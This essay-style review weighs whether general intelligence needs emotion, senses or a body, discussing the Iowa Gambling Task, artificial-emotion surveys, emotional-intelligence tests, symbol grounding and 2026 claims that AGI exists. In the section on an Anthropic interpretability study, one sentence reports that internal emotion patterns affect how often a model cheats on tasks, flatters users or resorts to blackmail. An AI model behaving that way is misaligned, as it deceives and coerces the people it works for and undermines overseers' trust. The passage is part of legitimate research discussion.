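| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Players aren't told that the game ends after 100 cards. The researchers paused it at intervals to ask what the players knew, and measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises when they sweat. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), they reported that healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat before risky choices, while they still couldn't say which decks were risky. The patients never began to sweat before risky choices, and some kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were. The researchers concluded that nonconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does.

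Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original researchers had asked only broad questions, such as what the players knew about the game, and people often leave out ideas they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the same questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire in which they rated each deck and estimated its wins and losses.

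Using the old questions, Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant findings of 1997. From the first round of the new questions, after 20 cards, most players could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. They reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it, and nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that would have justified the choice. Maia and McClelland accept that this doesn't prove conscious knowledge guided the players, but it means that a hidden bias isn't needed to explain their choices.

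The skin responses may instead have reflected uncertainty. In the original game, the bad decks had more variable results than the good ones. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing the good decks but still preferred them.

The patients' failure may also have a simpler cause. One bad deck pays out nine times before its first loss, which is $1,250, so players who are slow to give up an early favourite lose money. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people.

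Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their main claim was that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not people are conscious of them. They argued that giving up a previously preferred choice requires an emotional "stop" signal. They also asked why patients who knew which decks were bad had no skin responses, if knowledge causes those responses. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged region connects directly to areas that help select actions, so a signal to change course needn't pass through the body. They thought the hypothesis could still be true, but that all the existing evidence could be explained without it.

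The claim about unconscious guidance has lost most of its support from this game, but the game still shows that a patient can know the right choice and fail to make it. Language models showed a similar gap between knowledge and action in BIGAI's *NormAct* test. Giving them a list of the relevant social rules narrowed it, so narrowing such a gap doesn't always require emotion.

Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine could play the game well without anything like a gut feeling. A short program could keep a running average for each deck, usually choose the best and sometimes try the others. The hypothesis also wouldn't show that a machine needs a body. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that the hypothesis includes an "as-if" loop, in which the brain produces the effect of a bodily reaction without the reaction itself. Emotion can also make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues report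 that patients without normal emotional reactions do better than healthy people on certain tasks.

### Building artificial emotion

In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) review attempts to give machines states that serve some of the functions of emotion. They define artificial emotion as integrating emotional states into a system's internal representations and decisions, and they don't claim that such a system would feel anything.

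They conclude that "some form of emotional mechanism may become necessary" for highly autonomous AGI or for more natural interaction with people, and later call it "likely indispensable" for an AGI that is autonomous and socially embedded. By "emotional mechanism" they mean a controlled system of internal drives and evaluation. An autonomous agent has to prefer some outcomes to others, so on this reading the conclusion is true almost by definition.

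Their main counterexample, AlphaGo, has the same problem. They say the program, which beat the best human Go players, has no emotional mechanism. But they also cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks autonomous agents will inevitably have equivalents of emotion, because a trained part of the agent will predict how good or bad an outcome will be. AlphaGo has a network that estimates its chance of winning from each position, so by LeCun's standard it has at least a rudimentary form of emotion.

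Two of the survey's authors rated how developed each technique was. They rated a technique "mature" if it was widely used, with outside evaluation, in at least two fields, and "early" if it was a single laboratory's prototype or preliminary study that nobody had independently repeated.

| Rating | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Mature | Producing output in a requested emotional style |
| Partial | Showing emotion to keep users engaged; training on people's ratings of answers; giving emotionally important memories priority |
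| Early | Turning the stakes of a task into something like anxiety; learning emotional dimensions without human labels; changing strategy according to an emotional state |
| Absent | Truthful reports of the system's own states; standard measures; internal needs that motivate self-preservation; a safety control that can switch emotions off; a complete system that combines these functions |

The only technique the survey rates as mature is a form of emotional expression, which does not help a machine set priorities. The lower ratings depend on fine distinctions. One of the "early" examples is a robot that becomes more cautious and saves energy as its battery runs down, but this behavior is hard to tell apart from the internal needs that the survey rates as absent.

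There is also little evidence that these techniques make a system more generally intelligent. Li and colleagues report an experiment in which a memory network that tagged its contents with emotions scored 51.1% on an emotion-recognition dataset, against 46.1% without the tags. Emotional tags can be expected to help with recognising emotions, so a better test of general intelligence would give an agent many competing jobs and compare an emotional mechanism with an ordinary scheduler that had the same information and computing power.

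### Tests of emotional intelligence

Machines can reason well about people's emotions without an emotional mechanism of this kind. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, while people averaged 56% in the studies that originally validated the tests.

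In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and you have to say what Alfonso is most likely to feel (relief). Other questions are harder. In one, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and you have to choose among five responses, such as listening until he is calmer at the risk of being late.

The right answers came from experts or psychological theories, so a high score partly measures agreement with psychologists. The human scores were from older samples, such as 200 Australian undergraduates. Several of the tests are public, so the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Memorisation is less likely to explain the other half of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of the tests. When 467 people took both the old and new versions, the two were equally difficult, and people's scores on them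 were moderately correlated (0.46).

These results are good evidence that the models knew a lot about emotions, but managing one's own emotions is a different ability. One test question is what you would think if your boss ignored your success on a big project and complained about your other work. A person could choose the calm, constructive thoughts and still be furious when it happened, and a model that chooses them may have no anger to control. AI systems' success at persuading people is better evidence that they can use their knowledge of emotions in practice.

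### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Written answers reveal little about how a model produces them, so Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. A model's internal activity at each point in a text is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the stories about each emotion, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with a particular emotion, such as fear or pride.

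The patterns depended on more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the patterns changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the rest of the sentence stayed almost the same.

To find out whether the patterns affected the model's choices, the researchers offered it pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then artificially strengthened a pattern while the model read about some of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful"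 strengthened, or about 15% with "hostile" strengthened.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and report that they also affect how often the model cheats on tasks, flatters users or resorts to blackmail. The patterns therefore serve some of the functions of emotion, since they change what the model prefers and does. However, the researchers found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity the way a person's mood can. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may belong to the user or a fictional character, though the model can use earlier text to keep track of an emotion.

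The study doesn't show that general intelligence needs these patterns. Representing emotions helps a model trained to predict human writing, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. An intelligent system trained differently might not develop the patterns. Researchers could test their importance by interrupting an agent's long task with an emergency and suppressing the patterns in half the trials. If the agent still dealt with the emergency first in those trials, it would have some other way of setting priorities.

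### Whether the system feels anything

An emotional-intelligence test score doesn't show whether the test-taker feels anything. A system could get a perfect score by learning the correct answers from text, without feeling anything. A baby would fail every question, but few people doubt that babies feel distress.

Internal patterns are more relevant to whether a model has feelings, since they affect behaviour, but they don't settle it. Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience. The pattern for fear can become active because a user has a burglar at the door, so it may reflect the user's fear rather than the model's. Even if researchers found a lasting state that belonged to the model and worked as fear does, they would still need a theory of which physical or computational processes come with feelings, and there is no agreed theory. The model's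 own report wouldn't be enough either, because a system trained on human writing could describe fear convincingly whether or not it felt any.

Uncertainty about whether AI systems have feelings matters a great deal for how people ought to treat them, but less for whether they are generally intelligent. Someone who thinks an AGI must have feelings could try to name a task that no system without feelings could do. Without such a task, the requirement is only a matter of how AGI is defined.

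## Whether general intelligence needs embodied learning

People learn what "heavy" means by lifting things, and every generally intelligent being so far has grown up with a body. A computer without a body has never lifted anything, and researchers who think this will hold it back give different reasons. Some doubt that its words can mean anything to it, some think that nobody can write skill down as a list of facts, and some think that a mind has to act on the world and learn from what happens. These reasons call for different remedies. For example, a camera might be enough to connect the word "cup" to cups, but it wouldn't let the computer find out what happens when it pushes one.

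### How words get their meaning

Kugele and Franklin's example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad also describes an easier version, in which the learner already has a first language. People have deciphered ancient scripts in roughly this way, by drawing on a language they knew and on their experience of the world.

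Harnad thinks a purely symbolic computer program is worse off than a person learning a second language, because it has no first language to relate the new symbols to. It combines symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the output, but that doesn't show that the program understands it, just as a book doesn't understand the words printed in it. The symbol grounding problem is how a symbol could mean something to the system that uses it and not only to the people who read it.

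His proposed solution starts with the senses. A system could ground the word "horse" like this:

1. It forms internal copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, so it can tell how alike two views are.
2. It learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and ignores the rest.
3. It attaches the name "horse" to anything with those features.
4. It combines grounded names into descriptions of new things. If it can also recognise stripes, somebody can tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it can then identify the first zebra it sees.

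Because of the last step, a system can learn most words without directly experiencing what they refer to. The earlier steps require a camera and some way of learning the categories, but not hands or legs. Harnad mentions a history of interacting with things, but his account relies mostly on recognizing them. His argument therefore supports the need for senses more than the need for a body that acts.

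The argument's implications for language models are less clear. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticized only symbolic AI, whereas Searle's objection also covered neural networks. Harnad hoped that neural networks would learn the features that ground a system's symbols. But a model that learns only from text has no cameras either, so the worry about the dictionary applies to it too. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that constraints inherent in language on a very large scale may explain why they still perform so well.

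If he is right about that, grounding may matter less to what a system can do than the dictionary example implies. A person with only the dictionary can't do anything useful with Chinese, while a language model can explain why nobody should heat an empty kettle. Someone could still say that the word "kettle" means nothing to the model, but that claim is about what counts as understanding and no longer predicts which tasks the model will fail.

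Kremelberg goes much further in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence* (2019), arguing from human neuroscience that all agents likely need a body, and that an AGI's body should be as similar as possible to a human one. Understanding language engages some of the brain areas that people use to sense and move, and grounding even the word "chair" seems to require skills such as recognizing chairs and responding to them properly. But this evidence comes from one species and doesn't establish that other agents would have to understand words the same way. Kremelberg also allows that embodied experience may be only an efficient way to give a machine's symbols meaning, which is a far more modest claim.

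Researchers who study how people ground their concepts don't generally insist that the body alone grounds them, either. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* explains that the situation and regular features of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, can also shape a concept.

### Know-how and explicit facts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised early AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programs of that period typically contained facts and rules written by people, but Dreyfus thought that intelligent behaviour depends on a background of practical know-how that no list of facts and rules can capture. A customer in a restaurant knows how close to stand to a stranger and when to catch the waiter's eye, without having learned either as a rule. If programmers tried to write all such rules down, they would also need rules for deciding which ones mattered at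 each moment.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied a related idea around 1990, when he was building walking robots that moved like insects. Simple behaviours connected sensing directly to movement, so a leg that met an obstacle could lift higher. The robots checked the room itself as they walked, rather than a detailed stored model that might be out of date.

Dreyfus and Brooks had good reason to doubt that hand-written facts would be enough. But their criticism no longer separates systems with bodies from those without them as clearly, because neural networks don't work from a list of explicit facts either. A language model can follow conventions of polite conversation that no programmer wrote down. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) describes work in which researchers adapted a text-only model's internal representations to control a body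 with only brief training. He suggests that the text had already supplied much of the background Dreyfus considered missing.

Some know-how still seems to require practice. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual, because the rider has to make small corrections faster than she can think about them. The gap in BIGAI's *NormAct* test between knowing a social rule and following it also fits Dreyfus's view. Brooks's robots provide weaker evidence about general intelligence, since insects can walk the same way without having it. The robots show that a machine can do some things without a detailed model of the world, but planning a drug trial may require one.

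Another version of the argument is that language leaves things out. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, give the example of the question "Can I eat this banana?" The answer depends on who owns the banana, whether the person has an allergy, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is wax. They say that even an explanation of ripeness eventually relies on somebody having eaten bananas of a similar colour without harm.

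This is true, but the person who answers the question doesn't have to be the one who ate the bananas. A child can learn that a mushroom is poisonous without tasting it. Text passes on the results of other people's embodied learning, but it leaves out knowledge that nobody has recorded or could put into words, such as exactly how hard to squeeze a ripe peach.

### Learning from one's own actions

In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) object more to how language models learn than to what they know. Engineers train a model on a fixed set of data, and the model then changes little with experience. Paolo and his colleagues instead propose an agent that perceives, acts, remembers and keeps learning. They think only such an agent could truly understand the world, including which truths are worth knowing when it has to act.

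Acting has an advantage over watching. Suppose a machine watches hours of video in which people enter dark rooms, touch a switch and sit down, and the light comes on. It has to work out which of these actions turned on the light. A machine that can press the switch and leave everything else alone could find out in one attempt. It could also choose its next experiment based on what it still didn't know. A recording can provide the same information, but only if someone happened to do the right experiment.

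However, Paolo and colleagues use "embodied" very broadly, for anything that perceives its environment, affects it, learns from it and adapts. Their example is a router, which directs network traffic and could learn from how that traffic behaves. (The three work for Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment.) They also think social media recommendation systems are closer to embodiment than language models are, because the recommendation systems learn almost entirely from users' reactions.

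By this definition, the desk machine could be embodied without touching a cup. It writes programs, runs them and sees whether they work, so it would qualify if it kept learning from the results. This makes the argument more plausible but less distinctive. It supports a need for lasting learning from experience, which several definitions of AGI already include, but no special need for arms or legs.

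One of their main pieces of evidence does involve walking. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. When the lights were on, one kitten in each pair walked around in a kind of carousel, and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. It developed normally, while the carried kitten had trouble using sight to guide its movements. For example, the carried kitten didn't reliably put out its paws as a surface came near, or avoid what looked like a drop.

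The experiment shows that active interaction is vital to linking sight with movement. Paolo and colleagues take it to show that active interaction is vital to cognitive abilities more broadly, but it did not test reasoning or memory. The passenger kittens recovered within days once they could walk around in the light. This suggests that an animal needs practice to control its body, but perhaps not much if it has already seen a lot. A robot whose software had learned from video might also need only brief practice, although the kittens may have recovered quickly because of something particular to kittens.

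The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a weaker demand. His proposal for human-level AI centres on a world model, a part of the system that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted. Before pulling a tablecloth from under a glass, such a system could predict that the glass would fall and choose to lift it first. In 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning did write that language models have no "stable body or abiding world", so their common sense is "skin deep". But Tan and Jaiswal, who think AGI does need a body, note that LeCun's work on world models hardly mentions embodiment as a requirement.

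A machine could learn much of such a model from video, by watching thousands of glasses fall rather than dropping them itself. LeCun's argument therefore requires rich sensory data but not necessarily embodied learning, and the desk machine could satisfy it by training on recordings. Video has limits, since it doesn't show how heavy a closed box is until somebody lifts it. But it is easier to collect than a robot's experience, so it makes sense to test how much a machine can learn from recordings before concluding that it must act.

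### Whether a mind could think without senses

Chalmers argues that "pure thinkers" are possible, meaning beings that can think but have never been able to sense anything. He counts awareness of one's own body as sensing. If a pure thinker is possible, thought does not require senses.

Chalmers starts with a being that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a being seems possible, so he looks for something that would rule it out. One candidate is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but not for "two". Other theories hold that all thinking depends on relations to the environment, on the body or on movement. In each case he thinks the evidence supports the claim only for some kinds of thought.

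A pure thinker could think about more than numbers. It could wonder whether anything else exists and what causes its thoughts. If it could also receive and send text, as a language model does, it could learn about particular people and things by reading about them.

| Concept | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| "Two", "cause", "exists" | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama, water | Only through a description | Yes, by learning from people who have contact with them |
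| "Red", "loud", "walking" | Only in part | Only in part, though it could use the words knowledgeably |

Chalmers calls his case "a brisk overview" rather than a decisive argument, and being able to imagine something is not very strong evidence that it is possible. His challenge is still fair, because anyone who claims that all thought needs senses has to explain why arithmetic does. But even if a mind without senses is possible, it may be that nobody could ever build or train one. Chalmers thinks that a human born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think. His argument is therefore evidence against the claim that thought needs senses to have meaning, but it has little bearing on whether a mind needs them to develop.

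Chalmers also discusses whether senses improve thinking about other things, which is closer to the question of development. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standardised exams, such as those for lawyers, in a text-only version and a version that could also process images. The two usually got equal or very similar scores. Chalmers adds that if researchers put all the information from a set of images into words, a powerful enough text-only model should do about as well on written tasks as a model that had seen the images. This may be true in principle, but a full description of one crowded street would fill a book, and people don't write such descriptions, so in practice images give a model information that it would not otherwise get.

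*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) applies a similar idea to engineering. It describes a "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI, named after Helen Keller, the deaf-blind writer, and Stephen Hawking, the physicist who was almost completely paralysed for much of his life. Such an AGI would have human-level cognition and be very good at using tools, without having human-level senses or dexterity. It would still have to observe and affect a world that changes over time, but it could do so through a computer screen, keyboard and mouse.

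This description fits the desk machine closely. Voss and Jovanović also say that an AGI must keep learning in real time, so they share Paolo and colleagues' main complaint about language models but reject most of the emphasis on physical ability. However, their two examples show only that a person can be highly intelligent despite severe physical limits. Hawking could walk and use his hands until early adulthood. Keller became deaf and blind as a small child, but Chalmers points out that she kept touch, smell, taste and the sense of her own body.

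### Growing up without sight or hearing

People blind from birth provide a better test of how much language can replace experience, because they have never seen colour but grow up among people who talk about it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such people represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people did. They can know, for example, that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that a green strawberry is probably unripe.

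A blind person may still lack knowledge of what red looks like, but this gap has little effect on most of what people do with the concept, and nobody would regard it as a lack of general intelligence. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) likewise say that people can acquire concepts through their senses, through action or from language alone.

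In the 1960s and 1970s, a boarding school in Zagorsk, near Moscow, taught children who could neither see nor hear. The psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov and his colleagues began with everyday actions. A teacher would guide a child's hand as it lifted a spoon, then do less and less as the child took over. These shared actions led to gestures, and the gestures to words that teachers spelled into the child's hand. Four of the students graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in 1977.

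The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov saw this as evidence that the human mind comes from shared practical activity rather than from anything inborn. Critics pointed out that the four students had been able to see or hear in early childhood, and that some had learned to speak before they came to the school. The school may therefore have rebuilt and extended minds that had already begun to develop in the ordinary way. If so, the students' success is still remarkable, but it can't show that their teachers created those minds from the beginning.

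Even if Ilyenkov was right, the school would not support the idea of a mind without a body, because its method depended on touch, movement and constant company. The students' achievements suggest that a person can do without sight and hearing if these are available. But human evidence can't show which of them, if any, a machine needs, because every child has grown up with at least some of them.

### What language models learn about the physical world

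A language model can be deprived of bodily experience more completely than any child, and researchers can compare its concepts with people's. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick argues that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule out a language model as a model of the mind. She recommends comparing ungrounded models with grounded ones. If nobody can measure a difference, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question being studied.

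Xu and colleagues compared four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) with people on about 4,442 words. The models and the people rated each word on several scales. For "flower", for example, they rated how exciting a flower is, how much people experience it by smelling, and how much they experience it through movements of the torso. The researchers then checked whether a person's ratings were less similar to a model's than to another person's. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence of this.

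| Kind of scale | Examples | Model as close as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | Excitement, size, pleasantness | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Sight, smell, touch | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Movements of the hand, foot or torso | 2 of 20 |

This is what one would expect if text conveys feelings and abstract qualities better than it conveys physical experience. GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. Unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, it had learned from images as well as text. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that the correlation with people's ratings on the visual scale was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also tended to improve most on the scales most closely connected with sight.

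The images may explain these gains, but GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI did not publish. Gemini had also learned from images but had no successes on the sensory or motor scales, so the study can't establish that adding a sense is enough. All four models are also now old.

Much of the missing information also seems to be available without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. The model's agreement with people about which pairs of words are physically similar rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, although those ratings covered the senses but not movement.

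The model had no new experience of its own, so it must have learned from other people's reports of theirs, much as a blind person learns about colour. But it improved much less on the ratings when the researchers used a question-and-answer format for the extra training, so part of what it learned may have been how to fill in a certain kind of questionnaire. Matching people's ratings of smells and movements is also different from being able to smell or move.

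Newer and stronger models still differ from people in their open-ended answers. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list properties or situations associated with abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. They compared how often each word led to each kind of answer.

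| Task | Best model's correlation with people | People's estimated correlation with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating words on given scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 all gave too many associations with other words and too few emotions and internal states. Larger models were reliably closer to people at rating words, but not at listing properties. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the relevant information but don't use it spontaneously as people do.

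The first experiment has a weakness, because the human answers came from a German study and the models worked with English translations. The second experiment used different words and categories and found a gap of about the same size, so translation is unlikely to be the main cause.

These results are good evidence that language models don't think of "justice" quite as people do, but weak evidence that they can't reason about it. A judge who first thinks of "law" might be just as fair as one who thinks of an angry crowd. The difference would matter more if it predicted mistakes, for instance if models that rarely mentioned feelings also failed to foresee that a legal but humiliating punishment would cause resentment. The difference also doesn't show that a body would help, since the models were closer to people in how often they mentioned the senses and movement than in how often they mentioned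 emotions.

### What failure at housework would show

Tan and Jaiswal predict that most discerning AI researchers would not fully accept a claim of AGI until the system had successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions over a long period. Real surroundings keep changing while a machine computes its next action, and nobody can reset them after a mistake. Billions of people, including many who couldn't pass a law exam, cope with such conditions every day.

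This is a requirement of testing, and it is partly persuasive, because a long trial in conditions that nobody arranged for the machine is harder to prepare for than an exam. But, as with the Tong test, an office could provide such conditions just as well as a home could. Tan and Jaiswal reply that if physical skill is excluded from AGI, someone could exclude vision and language in the same way, until only abstract planning was left. Their reply shows that the boundary is a choice, but not that it has to include housework.

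A robot can fail at housework for several reasons, and only some of them are failures of intelligence. It might drop a plate because its fingers are slippery, because it misjudged where the plate was, or because it never planned where to put it down. One way to tell these causes apart is to have a person control the same robot remotely, using only its cameras and controls. If she also drops plates, the problem is probably the robot's body, but if she clears the table easily, the software needs to improve.

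Simulations remove some of the physical causes of failure, because a model doesn't have to balance or grip. For example, the models in *NormAct* often broke unspoken social rules, which poor grip can't explain. Social rules also matter in an office, so breaking them counts against a model under more definitions of general intelligence than dropping a plate would.

| Definition or test | Would failure at physical housework count against a system? |
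|---|---|
| Wozniak's coffee test | Yes, if it couldn't make coffee in an unfamiliar home |
| Zhu and BIGAI | Yes, though the home and the body can be virtual |
| ARC Prize's definition, read literally | Yes, because housework is a skill that people can learn |
| OpenAI's charter | To some extent, because physical work is only part of the economy |
| Legg and Hutter | Very little, because an environment as complex as a home has a tiny weight |
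| METR; Morris and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues | No, unless it revealed a weakness in something they do count, such as planning |

These disagreements would be easier to follow if people used separate names. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines "Embodied AGI" as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI, a system that can do varied, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as people can. Using that term, people could say that the desk machine was an AGI but not an embodied one. It would then be clear that the machine couldn't look after an elderly parent, and that people who wanted a new drug had no reason to wait for a robot.

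### Which requirement the evidence supports

The evidence for and against embodiment bears on different senses of "requires".

| Evidence | Sense of "requires" | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad's dictionary | Meaning | Symbols may need a link to the world, which senses could provide |
| Chalmers's pure thinkers | Meaning | Thought in general probably doesn't need senses, though some concepts do |
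| Held and Hein's kittens | Development | Guiding a body by sight takes practice in moving it |
| Blind and deaf-blind people | Development | Language, touch and movement can replace a great deal of sight and hearing |
| Comparisons of word concepts | Development | Text conveys abstract features better than physical ones, but training on people's reports can narrow the gap |
| Robots and simulated homes | Testing | Watching a system act can reveal failures that written questions miss |

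Experiments could do more to settle the developmental claim than the others, and Held and Hein's design would suit machines well. Researchers could let one system explore a workshop with a robot arm, choosing for itself what to lift, bend and break. A second system with the same design would receive a recording of everything the first one sensed and did, and a third would get only a written account. All three would then take the same tests. In some, they would use an unfamiliar tool after equal practice with the arm. In others, they would explain a physical accident, design a laboratory experiment or plan a business.

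If the active system did better only with tools, embodied learning would be important for robots but not for the desk machine. If it also did better at planning a business, the case for a body would be much stronger than it is now. If the second system matched the first on everything, recordings of another body's experience would have been enough.

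## Claims that AGI has arrived, and the case for dropping the term

In 2026 several prominent people said that AGI already existed, in systems that had no body and had learned mostly from recorded data. Four academics argued this in *Nature*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made similar claims in interviews, briefings and online posts. The academics gave a definition and defended it, but the two executives mostly did not.

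### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear" in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, the four define general intelligence by breadth and depth, meaning that a system must have abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and perform well in them.

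Chen and colleagues test each proposed requirement by asking whether people meet it. No person can know everything or do every mental task, so an AGI doesn't need to. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but this doesn't make human intelligence less general. Language models state falsehoods confidently, but people are intelligent despite having false memories and biases.

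Chen and colleagues sort the positive evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and conclude that if individual people are generally intelligent, so are these models.

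An earlier version of the claim set a lower bar. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the language models of the time were already AGI. As Musser explains, Agüera y Arcas thinks that predicting the next word of any text takes so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Chen and colleagues also require depth, so a system that can attempt any question but answers badly does not count as AGI.

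They answer the objection about bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, though he grew up able to move normally. They also say that autonomy makes AI systems more urgent to govern but not more intelligent. This is probably right if autonomy means having final goals. The ability to work unsupervised is different, because a system that loses track of a project after a day may lack memory, planning or the ability to notice its own mistakes, which most definitions count as parts of intelligence.

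The argument also has a gap, because it considers each missing ability separately. For each one, Chen and colleagues can point to people who lack it and are plainly intelligent, but those people have the other abilities. Similarly, a twin-engined airliner can fly with either engine out, but that doesn't show it can fly with both out. A language model may lack a body, lasting memory and reliable judgment all at once, and no human example shows that general intelligence is possible when all three are missing.

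Other critics object to the question. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is a loose collection of abilities. If so, a machine may have many of them, but there is no single thing that it has or lacks. The philosopher Edward Feser argues in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that one has to say what intelligence is before claiming to have found it. Chen and colleagues offer a working definition based on performance, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks intelligence is more than performance.

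### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

The most detailed reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They accuse Chen's group of weakening the term. They cite Goertzel, along with Legg and Hutter, to argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar settings. This is a fair description of how Goertzel's circle used the term, but Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industry and war, so the term has no single original meaning.

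Quattrociocchi and colleagues also distrust benchmarks. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. Developers now train models on benchmarks or on very similar material. The group cites medical research in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models hadn't been using those inputs. The models also became unstable after minor changes.

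Their best argument is that very different processes can produce the same answer. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason about people. However, the pigeons' limits do show up in their behaviour on any task other than sorting. A difference in process therefore matters most when it leads to different behaviour on other tasks.

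A study of news sources found that language models often gave the same reliability ratings as human evaluators, but differed from them when the evidence was thin or contradictory. In those cases people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material included a warning that the evidence was uncertain. An editor who relied on the models would be misled in the cases where she most needed help. The study dates from 2025, so researchers would have to repeat it to find out whether current systems have the same fault.

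The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but firms can be slow to adopt even a very capable system. Chen's group also regards profit as a possible result of intelligence rather than part of it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long projects and rely on people to set their tasks and check their work. The objection about long projects still applies, since agents are unreliable even on tasks that take several hours. The objection about persistent goals assumes that general intelligence requires meaning, which Chen's group rejects, so better performance wouldn't settle that disagreement.

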